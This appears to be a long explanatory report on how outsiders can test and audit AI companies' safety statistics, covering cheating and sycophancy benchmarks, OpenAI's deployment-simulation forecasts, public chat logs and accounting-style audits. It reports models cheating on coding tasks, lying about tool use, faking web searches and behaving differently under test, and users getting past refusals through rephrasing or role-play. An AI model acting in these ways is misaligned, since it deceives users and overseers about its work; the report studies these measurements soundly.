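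The 62.8% figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to find cheating, so it isn't the share of real tasks on which the model cheats. Most of the scenarios probably offer a tempting shortcut, which many real tasks don't. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of two kinds of misbehavior, each in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Measured rates also depend on what the tester can detect. NIST, the US standards agency, says its own counts of agents cheating show what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

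Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its results aren't uniformly favorable to any one customer group. For example, Google's newest models did poorly on cheating but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

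The tracker also covers sycophancy. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which appeared in November 2026, scored 17.0%. That score isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, because Anthropic graded real conversations, Gray Swan wrote its own test, and the two probably define sycophancy differently. A fair comparison would use both models' scores on Gray Swan's test, and even that would only show which model is more sycophantic on Gray Swan's prompts.

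OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was 69% to 75% less sycophantic than GPT-4o. To check a claim of improvement like this, an outsider has to run the old and new models on the same prompts, which is possible only while the company still offers both.

### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes at the top of many search results. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested them with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The answers were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

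The improvement is the most solid result. Errors fell by two-fifths on the same set of questions, so a change in what people search for can't explain the drop, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Google said that AI Overviews do better than Gemini 3 alone because they draw on search results. Gemini 3 alone was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests, and Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews supports Google's claim if the two tests were about equally hard.

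The Times multiplied the 9% error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to conclude that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The product is 450 billion a year, or about 51 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, used the same study to estimate up to 225 billion a year, which is what the 9% rate gives if half of all searches show an overview. Oumi did not measure the number of overviews or the difficulty of real searches.

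A Google spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people actually search for. This is a fair objection to the totals. If one in ten searches with an overview were as hard as a SimpleQA question, and Google got only 1% of the rest wrong, the overall error rate would be 1.8%, and Chandler's 225 billion would fall to 45 billion.

But real searches could also be harder than SimpleQA in some ways. SimpleQA's questions have settled answers, and people often search for things that are new, disputed or marketed. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google's AI put him at the top of its own list, citing his victory in a championship he had invented. Google dismissed most such examples as searches that nobody would really make. That is probably true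 of this one, but a company selling a dubious supplement could use the same trick. Google could settle the question by grading its AI's answers to a random sample of real searches.

Google also objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. It prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi responds that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two versions. At 91% accuracy, three points is a third of the 9% error rate, so this objection could matter more than Oumi suggests.

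Oumi used AI models to grade the answers and checked a small sample of their decisions by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, its own model for spotting unsupported claims made no false positive judgments, and about 3% of its judgments were false negatives. Even zero errors in 25 cases would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 11%, though the uncertainty is smaller if Oumi counted each claim in an overview separately.

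Oumi's finding about sources got less attention than the error rate, but it may matter more to people who check the answers. The share of correct answers that their linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. In February, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. But Oumi compared the answers with the passages Google linked to, and it doesn't know what else Google's model had read. Some claims may have support elsewhere on the same page. Oumi also sells tools for building models that detect unsupported claims, so it benefits when people worry about such claims.

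### When the companies' replies are fair

Companies have a few standard objections to outside tests, and each is sometimes right. One is that the test prompts are unrealistic. That is a fair objection when someone turns a test score into a rate for all users, as the Times did. It is a weak objection to GAO's testing, because the testers behaved as a determined attacker would. It is also weak against a comparison between companies, unless the unrealistic prompts hurt one company's model more than another's.

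Tests can also change how a model behaves. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations, where an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows someone is watching. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the test or a false one shifted their scores substantially, in opposite directions.

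If outside tests have the same flaw, researchers may overestimate even the failure rates, the only part of the formula they can measure. The study comes from OpenAI, which benefits from the conclusion and is the only party that can see the real conversations. It covers agents, so it may not apply to a chatbot asked for a diet plan. Replaying real conversations seems to reduce the problem, since OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models then suspect a test about as often as in normal use.

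Developers also often reply that researchers tested the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, and not the public app, which often has extra filters. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made the same multi-message attempts to obtain harmful content through both. ChatGPT produced it in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% through the app, so an API test alone would have overstated the app's rate. Gemini produced it in 62% through the API and 67% through the app, so this objection would not have held for Gemini.

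Even the ChatGPT result is ambiguous, because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the researchers had reached through the API. The extra filters, the different model or both could have caused the gap. Testing the app is the right way to learn what happens to ChatGPT's users. But many businesses build their own chatbots on the API, and their customers get whatever protection the API provides.

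Finally, companies say that the tested model is out of date. OpenAI answered CCDH that the test did not reflect its latest improvements. In OpenAI's own tests, the October 3 update to GPT-5 failed about 44% less often than the August version on requests for self-harm instructions. If the same improvement applied to CCDH's prompts, GPT-5's 63 harmful replies would have dropped to about 36, well below GPT-4o's 52.

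That makes the reply plausible as a description of ChatGPT in mid-October. But it doesn't justify OpenAI's August claim about GPT-5, or help people who used the August version in the meantime. Developers now update their models so often that nearly every careful study is out of date when it appears. GAO ran its tests in spring 2026 and published the results on November 18, after OpenAI and Google had released new models. A company that calls a study outdated can run the researchers' prompts on its current model and publish the score. If it doesn't, outsiders can repeat the test, as Gray Swan does with each new release.

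## Estimating real-world rates from public conversations

An outside test can measure how often a chatbot fails on a given type of prompt, but not how often real users send that type. Outsiders can avoid this problem by starting from real conversations instead of writing their own prompts. If they had a random sample of the prompts people send ChatGPT, they could have the current model answer them, grade the replies and estimate a failure rate for the whole product.

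Nobody outside OpenAI has a sample of its private traffic, but there are several large collections of conversations that people agreed to publish, posted themselves or gave to researchers. Only a company with private traffic can check how well these collections represent it, and OpenAI has done this for its own models.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation and used it for the GPT-5.6 forecasts described earlier. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, picks user messages at random and deletes everything after them. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form and then about a missing receipt, GPT-5.4 might get the conversation up to the second question, including GPT-5.2's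 first answer, and answer that question itself.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions) then checks each reply for the kinds OpenAI does track, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

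OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Of the 20 behaviors it tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about what a web search returned.

### How close the forecasts came

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says the predictions of error trends were correct 92% of the time. That figure means the direction of change was right in 12 of 13 cases. It covers only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only the nine kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Predictions based on the hard prompts were right about the direction in 7 of the 13 cases, or 54%.

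Part of that gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed on its hard prompts, so they predicted no change three times, and OpenAI scored each as a miss. Of the other ten changes, the simulation correctly predicted nine and the hard prompts seven. The simulation also correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes across all 20 behaviors, including the deceptive ones, which the hard prompts don't cover.

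A simpler forecast is to assume that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed a lot, but on only 3 of the 9 stable ones. A company can't tell which behaviors are in which group until after release, when it no longer needs the forecast.

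The category results are more informative than the averages. All the rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
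| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A company that learned this before release could delay the model or fix it. But the simulation also predicted a small fall in emotional reliance, and the rate rose to two and a half times its old level. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

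OpenAI traced most of its large errors to the replay software. When it had GPT-5.4 replay GPT-5.4's own conversations, the rates should have matched production, but those for the worst categories didn't. OpenAI estimates that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without that problem, and says it has since fixed the main suspected cause. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors as roughly ten times larger.

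OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly before the release, which made it harder to adjust them later to fit the results. It then improved its software and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, more than a month after the release but a day before the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two mistakes in its comparison figures that had both made the simulation look better than it was. Correcting them weakened the evidence that simulation beats hard prompts, and OpenAI says this result should no longer count as confirmatory. OpenAI describes errors in this much detail for few of its other statistics.

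These comparisons can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produced both numbers. If it misses half of all cases of emotional reliance both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

The paper also reports that misbehavior rates typically varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and its successor. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions after launch. But a company that publishes one week's figure could, even unintentionally, have picked an unusually good week.

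### The traffic OpenAI left out

The 1.3 million conversations cover only some of what people do with OpenAI's models. OpenAI included only conversations with Thinking models, which reason before they answer, from users who let the company improve its models with their chats. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from its employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, its coding agent.

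Some of these exclusions protect privacy and others were due to technical limits, but the missing conversations probably differ from the rest. Someone who wants to ask about a drug problem may well use a Temporary Chat, or may already have opted out of training. Business software and coding agents also fail in ways that don't occur in a chat about recipes.

Suppose the excluded traffic were 30% of the total and failed three times as often as the rest. A measured rate of 30 per 100,000 would then correspond to 48 per 100,000 for all traffic. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much traffic the filters removed, so readers can't do this calculation with real numbers. Because it filtered the production figures in the same way, the exclusions don't make the forecasts look better or worse. But neither the forecasts nor the production figures are rates for "ChatGPT" as most people would understand it.

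Rare behaviors are another gap. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a product that handles a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

### WildChat as a public substitute

OpenAI then tried the method on WildChat, a collection of chats that anyone can download. The chats date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish anonymized transcripts. OpenAI had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the graded results with production rates.

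The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. They also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results are surprisingly good for conversations from the GPT-4 era, and they suggest that much of a model's misbehavior depends on the model and on fairly ordinary prompts rather than on what people are asking this year.

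The factor of 2.44 is an average, so many individual estimates are worse. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post by two of the OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of WildChat estimates fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, meaning they could be up to about 11 times too high or too low.

WildChat did worst on six behaviors connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the others. They also report an average error factor of only 3.6 across eight behaviors that include these six, so the two figures must use different measures. The poor results are easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user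 only says hello.

People also use chatbots differently now. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, using OpenAI's data, that practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Outsiders can partly correct for this by reweighting, as pollsters do when their sample contains too many pensioners. OpenAI publishes breakdowns of what people use ChatGPT for, so a researcher could sort WildChat by topic, measure the failure rate in each topic and weight those rates by the topics' current shares.

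Suppose a model fails on 10 in 100,000 writing requests, 60 in 100,000 requests for advice and 20 in 100,000 of everything else. If a collection is 34% writing and 20% advice, the overall rate is about 25 in 100,000. Reweighting it to 21% writing and 28% advice raises the rate to about 29. The correction is small because the mix of requests changed less than the failure rates differ between categories. Reweighting can't help if the people who asked WildChat for advice in 2023 wanted different kinds of advice than people who ask ChatGPT today.

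Newer data should help more, and a later release of WildChat runs to the end of July 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). OpenAI could repeat its comparison on that release and publish the new error factor.

### Checking a company's claim

Suppose an outsider replays WildChat with a company's current model and estimates that 30 replies in 100,000 encourage emotional reliance. Dividing and multiplying by 2.44 gives a range of roughly 12 to 73. If the company claims a rate of 20, that is well within the range and the estimate gives no reason to doubt it, but a claim of 5 is outside it and deserves an explanation.

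But the estimate doesn't refute a claim of 5, because the wider range, which covers 95% of OpenAI's WildChat estimates, runs from about 3 to 330. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the estimates are too high as often as too low, an outsider can calculate how surprising each claim would be.

| Company's claim, per 100,000 | Outsider's estimate is higher by | Share of estimates at least this much too high |
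|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 times | 37% |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 23% |
| 5 | 6 times | 7% |
| 2 | 15 times | 1% |

An outsider who found a sixfold gap could reasonably ask the company for its method and error rates, but would need a gap closer to fifteenfold, or a second kind of evidence, to accuse it of publishing a false figure.

Real outsiders will probably do worse than the table suggests, because OpenAI had advantages they lack. It ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems as ChatGPT, while an outsider using the API may miss some of them. It used the same grader for both sets of rates, while an outsider would have to write new grading instructions from one-line descriptions of each behavior. OpenAI's grader could also read the model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't read that reasoning, the average error on deceptive behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although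 the difference could be due to chance.

An outsider can reduce these problems by calibrating on an older model whose rate the developer has published. OpenAI published a harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. If a researcher replays WildChat with GPT-5.4, applies their own grader and gets 32 per 100,000, their method finds about half of what OpenAI's does. A result of 15 for a newer model would then correspond to about 30 by OpenAI's method. This corrects for an unusual grader and unrepresentative prompts, provided that each distorts both models' results by the same factor.

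Calibration treats the older published figure as correct, so it would never reveal that a company had always understated its rates by half. It also fails when the company changes its method, as OpenAI did between its GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards. A researcher who had calibrated on the older harassment figure would have wrongly concluded that the newer one was far too low.

Claims of improvement are harder to check, because comparisons using WildChat identify the better model only 63.9% of the time. If a reader thinks a company's claim that its new model is safer is 80% likely to be true, one WildChat comparison that contradicts the claim should lower that to about 69%, and one that agrees should raise it to about 88%. The 63.9% figure includes many pairs of models with nearly equal rates, so the test may be better at confirming large improvements than small ones.

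Only OpenAI could produce these error factors, since nobody else can see its production traffic. An outsider who uses the factor of 2.44 to check OpenAI's figures is therefore relying on OpenAI's own measurements. The study includes results that are unflattering to the company, which makes deliberate distortion less likely, but an honest mistake in the production rates would carry over into the factor.

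The factor may not apply to other companies. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and the researchers say they don't know whether it predicts those models' behavior especially well. Anthropic and Google could each run the same comparison with their own traffic and publish one number per behavior, without releasing any conversations.

For now, public conversations are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating their rates. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, a tool for generating test conversations made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The rankings from the two tools agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

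Sheahan and Carroll concede that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with a different grader and got almost the same order, but that grader, o3, is also from OpenAI. A grader from another company would be a better check. The agreement may also mean only that some models are generally more careful than others, and that both tests detect this.

### Refusals in public logs

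Public logs also contain the original replies, so researchers can study how models behaved with real people without replaying the conversations. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) labeled refusals in about 354,000 English conversations with 15 models, drawn from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a research website where visitors tried out different models in 2023.

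For three OpenAI models, Kireyev has both a general WildChat sample and a sample limited to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky.

| Model | Refused replies, general sample | Refused replies, risky prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.9% | 14.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini refused least often of the three in the general sample and most often on the risky prompts, so a company could truthfully advertise either ranking. A few heavy users can also strongly affect these figures, since the 20,690 risky conversations with GPT-4.1 mini came from only about 1,000 people.

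Refusal rates can change a lot even when the model doesn't. In Kireyev's data, the refusal rate in risky conversations with one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, most likely because people were sending it different prompts. If a company had announced a new safety filter that winter, the filter would have appeared to triple the refusal rate.

A refusal rate also doesn't show whether a user can get an answer by trying again. In the log, ten GPT-4 Turbo conversations contain the same prompt, word for word, requesting a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once, so a user who kept trying could get the story, much as GAO's testers got their plans.

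Among users who wrote again after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried a trick such as asking the model to play a character without rules. A count of refused messages will therefore exceed the number of refused requests, and one persistent user can add a dozen. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal also made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, which gives companies a commercial reason to want a lower refusal rate.

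The choice of grader also affects the results. For GPT-4o mini's general sample, one grader counted 978 refusals among the risky prompts and another counted 339. Many of the disputed replies are probably partial refusals.

Kireyev warns against applying the results to consumer products, because visitors to both websites tended to be enthusiasts and people testing the models. Such users probably try to provoke refusals more often than the average ChatGPT customer does. The logs still show that a refusal rate of a few percent was ordinary for OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025. A company that reported 0.01% for a similar model and similar traffic would have to explain what it counted as a refusal.

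### Shared, posted and donated conversations

WildChat users knew that strangers might read their messages. ChatGPT and its competitors let users create a public link to a conversation after it ends, and many people post these links online. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 such conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025.

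These users wrote their messages without a researcher watching, and the replies come from the real apps, with their filters and search tools. But the users chose which conversations to publish. People tend to post an exchange because it is funny, useful or outrageous, and few would post one about their own suicidal thoughts. If 0.5% of all conversations involve a crisis, and people are a tenth as likely to share those as any other, about 0.05% of shared conversations will involve one. An outsider who found that rate might then accuse a company of exaggerating when it had honestly published 0.5%. Shocking replies from the chatbot could instead be overrepresented, because users like to show them off.

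The rate of harmful messages depends heavily on the dataset. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. WildChat's users may have been more daring because they didn't need their own account, or people may avoid sharing their worst messages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that ShareChat and WildChat also differ in geography and model version, so the gap can't be attributed to sharing alone.

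Comparisons between products are also unreliable. The moderation tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies in ShareChat and 2.9% of ChatGPT's, but Grok's users also wrote more messages that it flagged. Yan and colleagues found that, on all five platforms, users who write toxic messages tend to get more toxic replies. The ranking also depends on the detector. Claude had the highest rate of toxic replies of the five products by one detector, but a lower rate than Grok or Gemini by OpenAI's tool. Claude's rates are the least certain of the five because they come from only 946 conversations.

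Outsiders can nearly recount the traffic of one product, the @grok account on X, because anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. *@GrokSet* (2026) collects 182,707 of these threads, containing about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. If xAI published a figure for how often @grok insults people on X, researchers could check it against the public replies without asking xAI for logs. The collection leaves out threads with fewer than two turns, and it is probably also missing posts that people deleted before the researchers collected them. It also can't show how Grok behaves in private conversations in its own app, where people presumably ask for different things.

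Donated conversations come closest to the data a company holds. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a panel of 73,852 US volunteers who gave researchers access to a year of their ChatGPT chats. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Because the researchers know their panelists' ages and whether they have children, they can compare groups. For example, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers.

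A panel of this size (65,689 adults) could test OpenAI's mental-health estimates. If every panelist used ChatGPT in a given week, OpenAI's October 2025 rates would imply about 46 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 99 with signs of suicidal planning. The first number could vary by about 13 either way by chance, so the panel could distinguish a rate of 0.07% from one of 0.15%, but not from 0.06%. The panelists averaged only about one conversation a week, so some were inactive in most weeks and the real margin would be wider.

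Researchers who follow the same panelists for 52 weeks could also count how many have a crisis during that time and measure how long each crisis lasts. OpenAI's one-week estimate included neither figure.

The panel's weakness is that the people who join don't represent all users. Someone with paranoid delusions is unlikely to share a year of private conversations with a university, and figures that cover only adults leave out teenagers. Researchers can weight a panel to match the country's age and income, but they can't correct for differences in people's willingness to share their conversations. A crisis rate from the panel would therefore probably be too low. A rate higher than OpenAI's would be strong evidence against OpenAI's figure, but a lower rate would prove little.

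Estimates also depend on how a category is defined. Rutgers found that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health and medicine, but the share was 22% when the measure included any health content, such as emotional support. A company could quote the lower figure to appear cautious about medical advice, or the higher one to sell a health product.

Rutgers publishes totals but not the conversations, which is the right choice for people who donated their medical questions. But other researchers can't replay the conversations with a new model or apply their own grader, as they can with WildChat. They have to trust Rutgers' count instead of OpenAI's, although Rutgers has no product to sell.

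## Independent audits of company figures

In an audit, an independent party checks a published figure against the company's records. An auditor inside OpenAI could count conversations that nobody would donate or share, while Rutgers can count only those its volunteers donated. No AI developer appears to have published an audit of a deployment statistic, but accountants have audited similar figures at Facebook, and European law will soon require yearly audits of ChatGPT.

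### Checking one rate

To audit OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, auditors would first get a written definition of those signs, detailed enough that two people working independently would usually classify the same conversation the same way. The definition would have to make clear whether to count someone who is worried about a friend, or someone who mentions an attempt ten years ago. "Weekly user" also needs a definition, because one person may have two accounts and a family may share one.

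Small differences in counting rules can multiply a total. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), removing a Facebook post with four photos adds five to the company's count of content acted on, one for each photo and one for the post. Removing the same post on Instagram adds one.

Next, the auditors check that the logs are complete, since a random sample from an incomplete log gives a precise estimate for the wrong group of people. They can compare the log with a record that another team keeps for a different purpose, such as the servers' count of requests. If the servers handled a billion requests that week and the log holds 930 million, OpenAI has to account for the other 70 million. This check gets harder as records are deleted, so the auditors should draw their sample during that week or have the company preserve a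 copy of the log.

Companies can do some of this checking themselves. Meta (2022) describes computing each of its enforcement metrics at least twice, with separate programs, and comparing the results. An auditor using this method would want to write one of the programs.

The auditors then draw a random sample of users, using their own random numbers so the company can't predict whom they will pick. The sample must include users the grader did not flag, because auditors who read only flagged conversations can measure the grader's precision but can't learn about the cases it missed.

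The people who label the sample should not know which users the grader flagged or what result the company hopes for. More than one person should label each case, because human mistakes, like the grader's, can outnumber the real cases of a rare behavior.

Meta has at least two people review every sampled view, and a third breaks ties. If each reviewer wrongly marks 1% of healthy users and their mistakes are independent, the group wrongly marks about 0.03% of them, which would still inflate a rate of 0.15% by a fifth. Reviewers trained on the same guidelines also tend to make the same mistakes, so a sensible auditor would have a clinician recheck every positive case.

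Finally, the auditors recompute the rate from their labels, compare it with the published figure and give an opinion, for which accountants have four standard forms. A clean opinion means the figure is right in all material respects, a qualified opinion means it is right except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means it is wrong. Auditors who could not get enough evidence issue a disclaimer, which means they give no opinion. The auditors should set a numerical threshold for a material error before they see the results. For a crisis rate, they might treat any error of more than a fifth as material.

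### How many cases the auditors must read

To estimate a rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, auditors need a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

An audit needs a sample of about 64,000 users to measure a rate of 0.15% to within a fifth, meaning that the estimate will fall between 0.12% and 0.18% in 19 audits out of 20. Checking OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible psychosis or mania with the same relative margin requires about 960,000 messages.

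| Published rate | Sample to get within half | Within a fifth | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of users | 10,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |
| 0.07% of users | 22,000 | 137,000 | 548,000 |
| 0.01% of messages | 154,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| Real cases in the sample | 15 | 96 | 384 |

The bottom row explains the others, because precision depends on how many real cases the auditors find. The rarer the behavior, the more people they must review to find 96 cases. The product's total number of users hardly matters, so a sample of 64,000 works about as well for 800 million users as for 8 million.

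If a reviewer needs one minute for each user's week of chats, reviewing 64,000 users takes about 1,070 hours, or roughly half a working year for one person. Reviewing 960,000 messages at 15 seconds each takes 4,000 hours. Having two people review each item would double both figures. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a nonprofit auditor might not be able to.

Auditors can review fewer users if they sample flagged and unflagged users separately. Suppose the grader catches 80% of the real cases and flags 0.3% of users, of whom 40% are real cases. The cases it misses are then 0.03% of all users, scattered among the unflagged users. A random sample of 64,000 users would contain only about 190 flagged users. If the auditors instead review about 1,200 flagged and 13,800 unflagged users and weight each group by its true size, those 15,000 users give the same precision as the 64,000. For the message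 rate, a similar grader would reduce the sample from 960,000 messages to about 200,000.

How many users the auditors need depends on the grader's quality, which they can't know until they have read a pilot sample. If the grader caught only half the real cases, they would need about 35,000 users. The 15,000 figure is also a bare minimum, because the unflagged group would contain only about four missed cases, and one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.007 percentage points.

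Catching a badly wrong figure takes much less work than measuring the right one. Suppose a company claims a rate of 0.05% when the true rate is 0.15%. A random sample of 10,000 users should contain about 15 cases, rather than the five or so the claim implies. If auditors challenge the company whenever they find ten or more cases, they will wrongly challenge a correct claim of 0.05% about 3% of the time and catch this false claim about 93% of the time.

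When auditors find no failures in a random sample of n cases, the statistical rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean conversations support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. A claim of less than one in 200,000, the rate of the rarest behavior that OpenAI expects its replay method to measure, requires 600,000 clean conversations.

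The rule covers only failures that the reviewers would recognize. If they recognize half, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models had come from 30,000 randomly chosen accounts and a detector that catches half of all attackers, up to 0.02% of accounts, or 200 per million, could still belong to attackers.

### What EY certified at Facebook

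The closest precedent for auditing a deployment statistic is Facebook's. *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020), a post that Meta kept updating, recounts that the company promised an independent audit in August 2020, chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021, and published the result in May 2022. The process took 21 months and covered one quarter's figures, for October to December 2021.

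EY gave a clean opinion, finding that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated its metrics fairly "in all material respects". The metrics included prevalence, which Meta estimates by having people label a sample of views. The published prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook was 0.11% to 0.12% of views.

EY stated that it gave no assurance about how Meta identifies and labels content that breaks its rules, but prevalence rates are calculated from those labels. Suppose Meta's reviewers had labeled a million views and marked 1,150 as bullying. EY could confirm that the sample was drawn properly and that 1,150 in a million is 0.115%. If the reviewers had missed another 1,150, the true rate would have been 0.23%, and EY's opinion would have been the same.

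EY therefore checked the data and the arithmetic, the middle and end of the procedure above, and left the definition and the labels to Meta. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results. EY expressed no opinion on an appendix by Meta, which is the source for both the two-reviewer rule and the statement that Meta's samples come from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that make up more than 90% of views.

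An audited figure can also be accurate but not very informative to the public. Meta acted on 6.1 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content on Facebook and had found 98.8% of them before a user reported them. It calls this share its "proactive rate". If users had posted 60 million such items, the rate would still have been 98.8%, although Meta would have missed about nine out of ten.

Meta's audited figures also show that Facebook users appealed about 21,600 spam decisions that quarter, while Meta restored 54.1 million pieces of content it had treated as spam. Nearly all the corrections must therefore have come from Meta finding its own mistakes. Similarly, the 1,000 bans Anthropic reversed, compared with 35,000 appeals, may be a small part of its errors if it does not look for mistakes beyond those appeals.

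EY's work still had value, because an accountant who traces the data would probably notice if a company had dropped an awkward week or changed a formula to get a better number. But it doesn't address Arturo Béjar's complaint, which was about the definition. A similar audit of OpenAI's 0.15% would establish that the grader flagged that share of users, but not whether the grader was right. It would therefore leave out the largest known source of doubt about that figure, which is the grader's errors.

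### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content. Its strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service in that tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the serious risks its service poses to society, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year.

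The audit covers whether OpenAI meets its duties under the law, so it won't automatically test the statistics OpenAI publishes. Article 37 of the Act allows an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and auditors who could not examine something must explain why. If OpenAI cited its crisis estimates in a risk assessment, an auditor judging whether the assessment was diligent would have good reason to ask how OpenAI measured them. If OpenAI left them out, the auditor could ask why but might never check the numbers.

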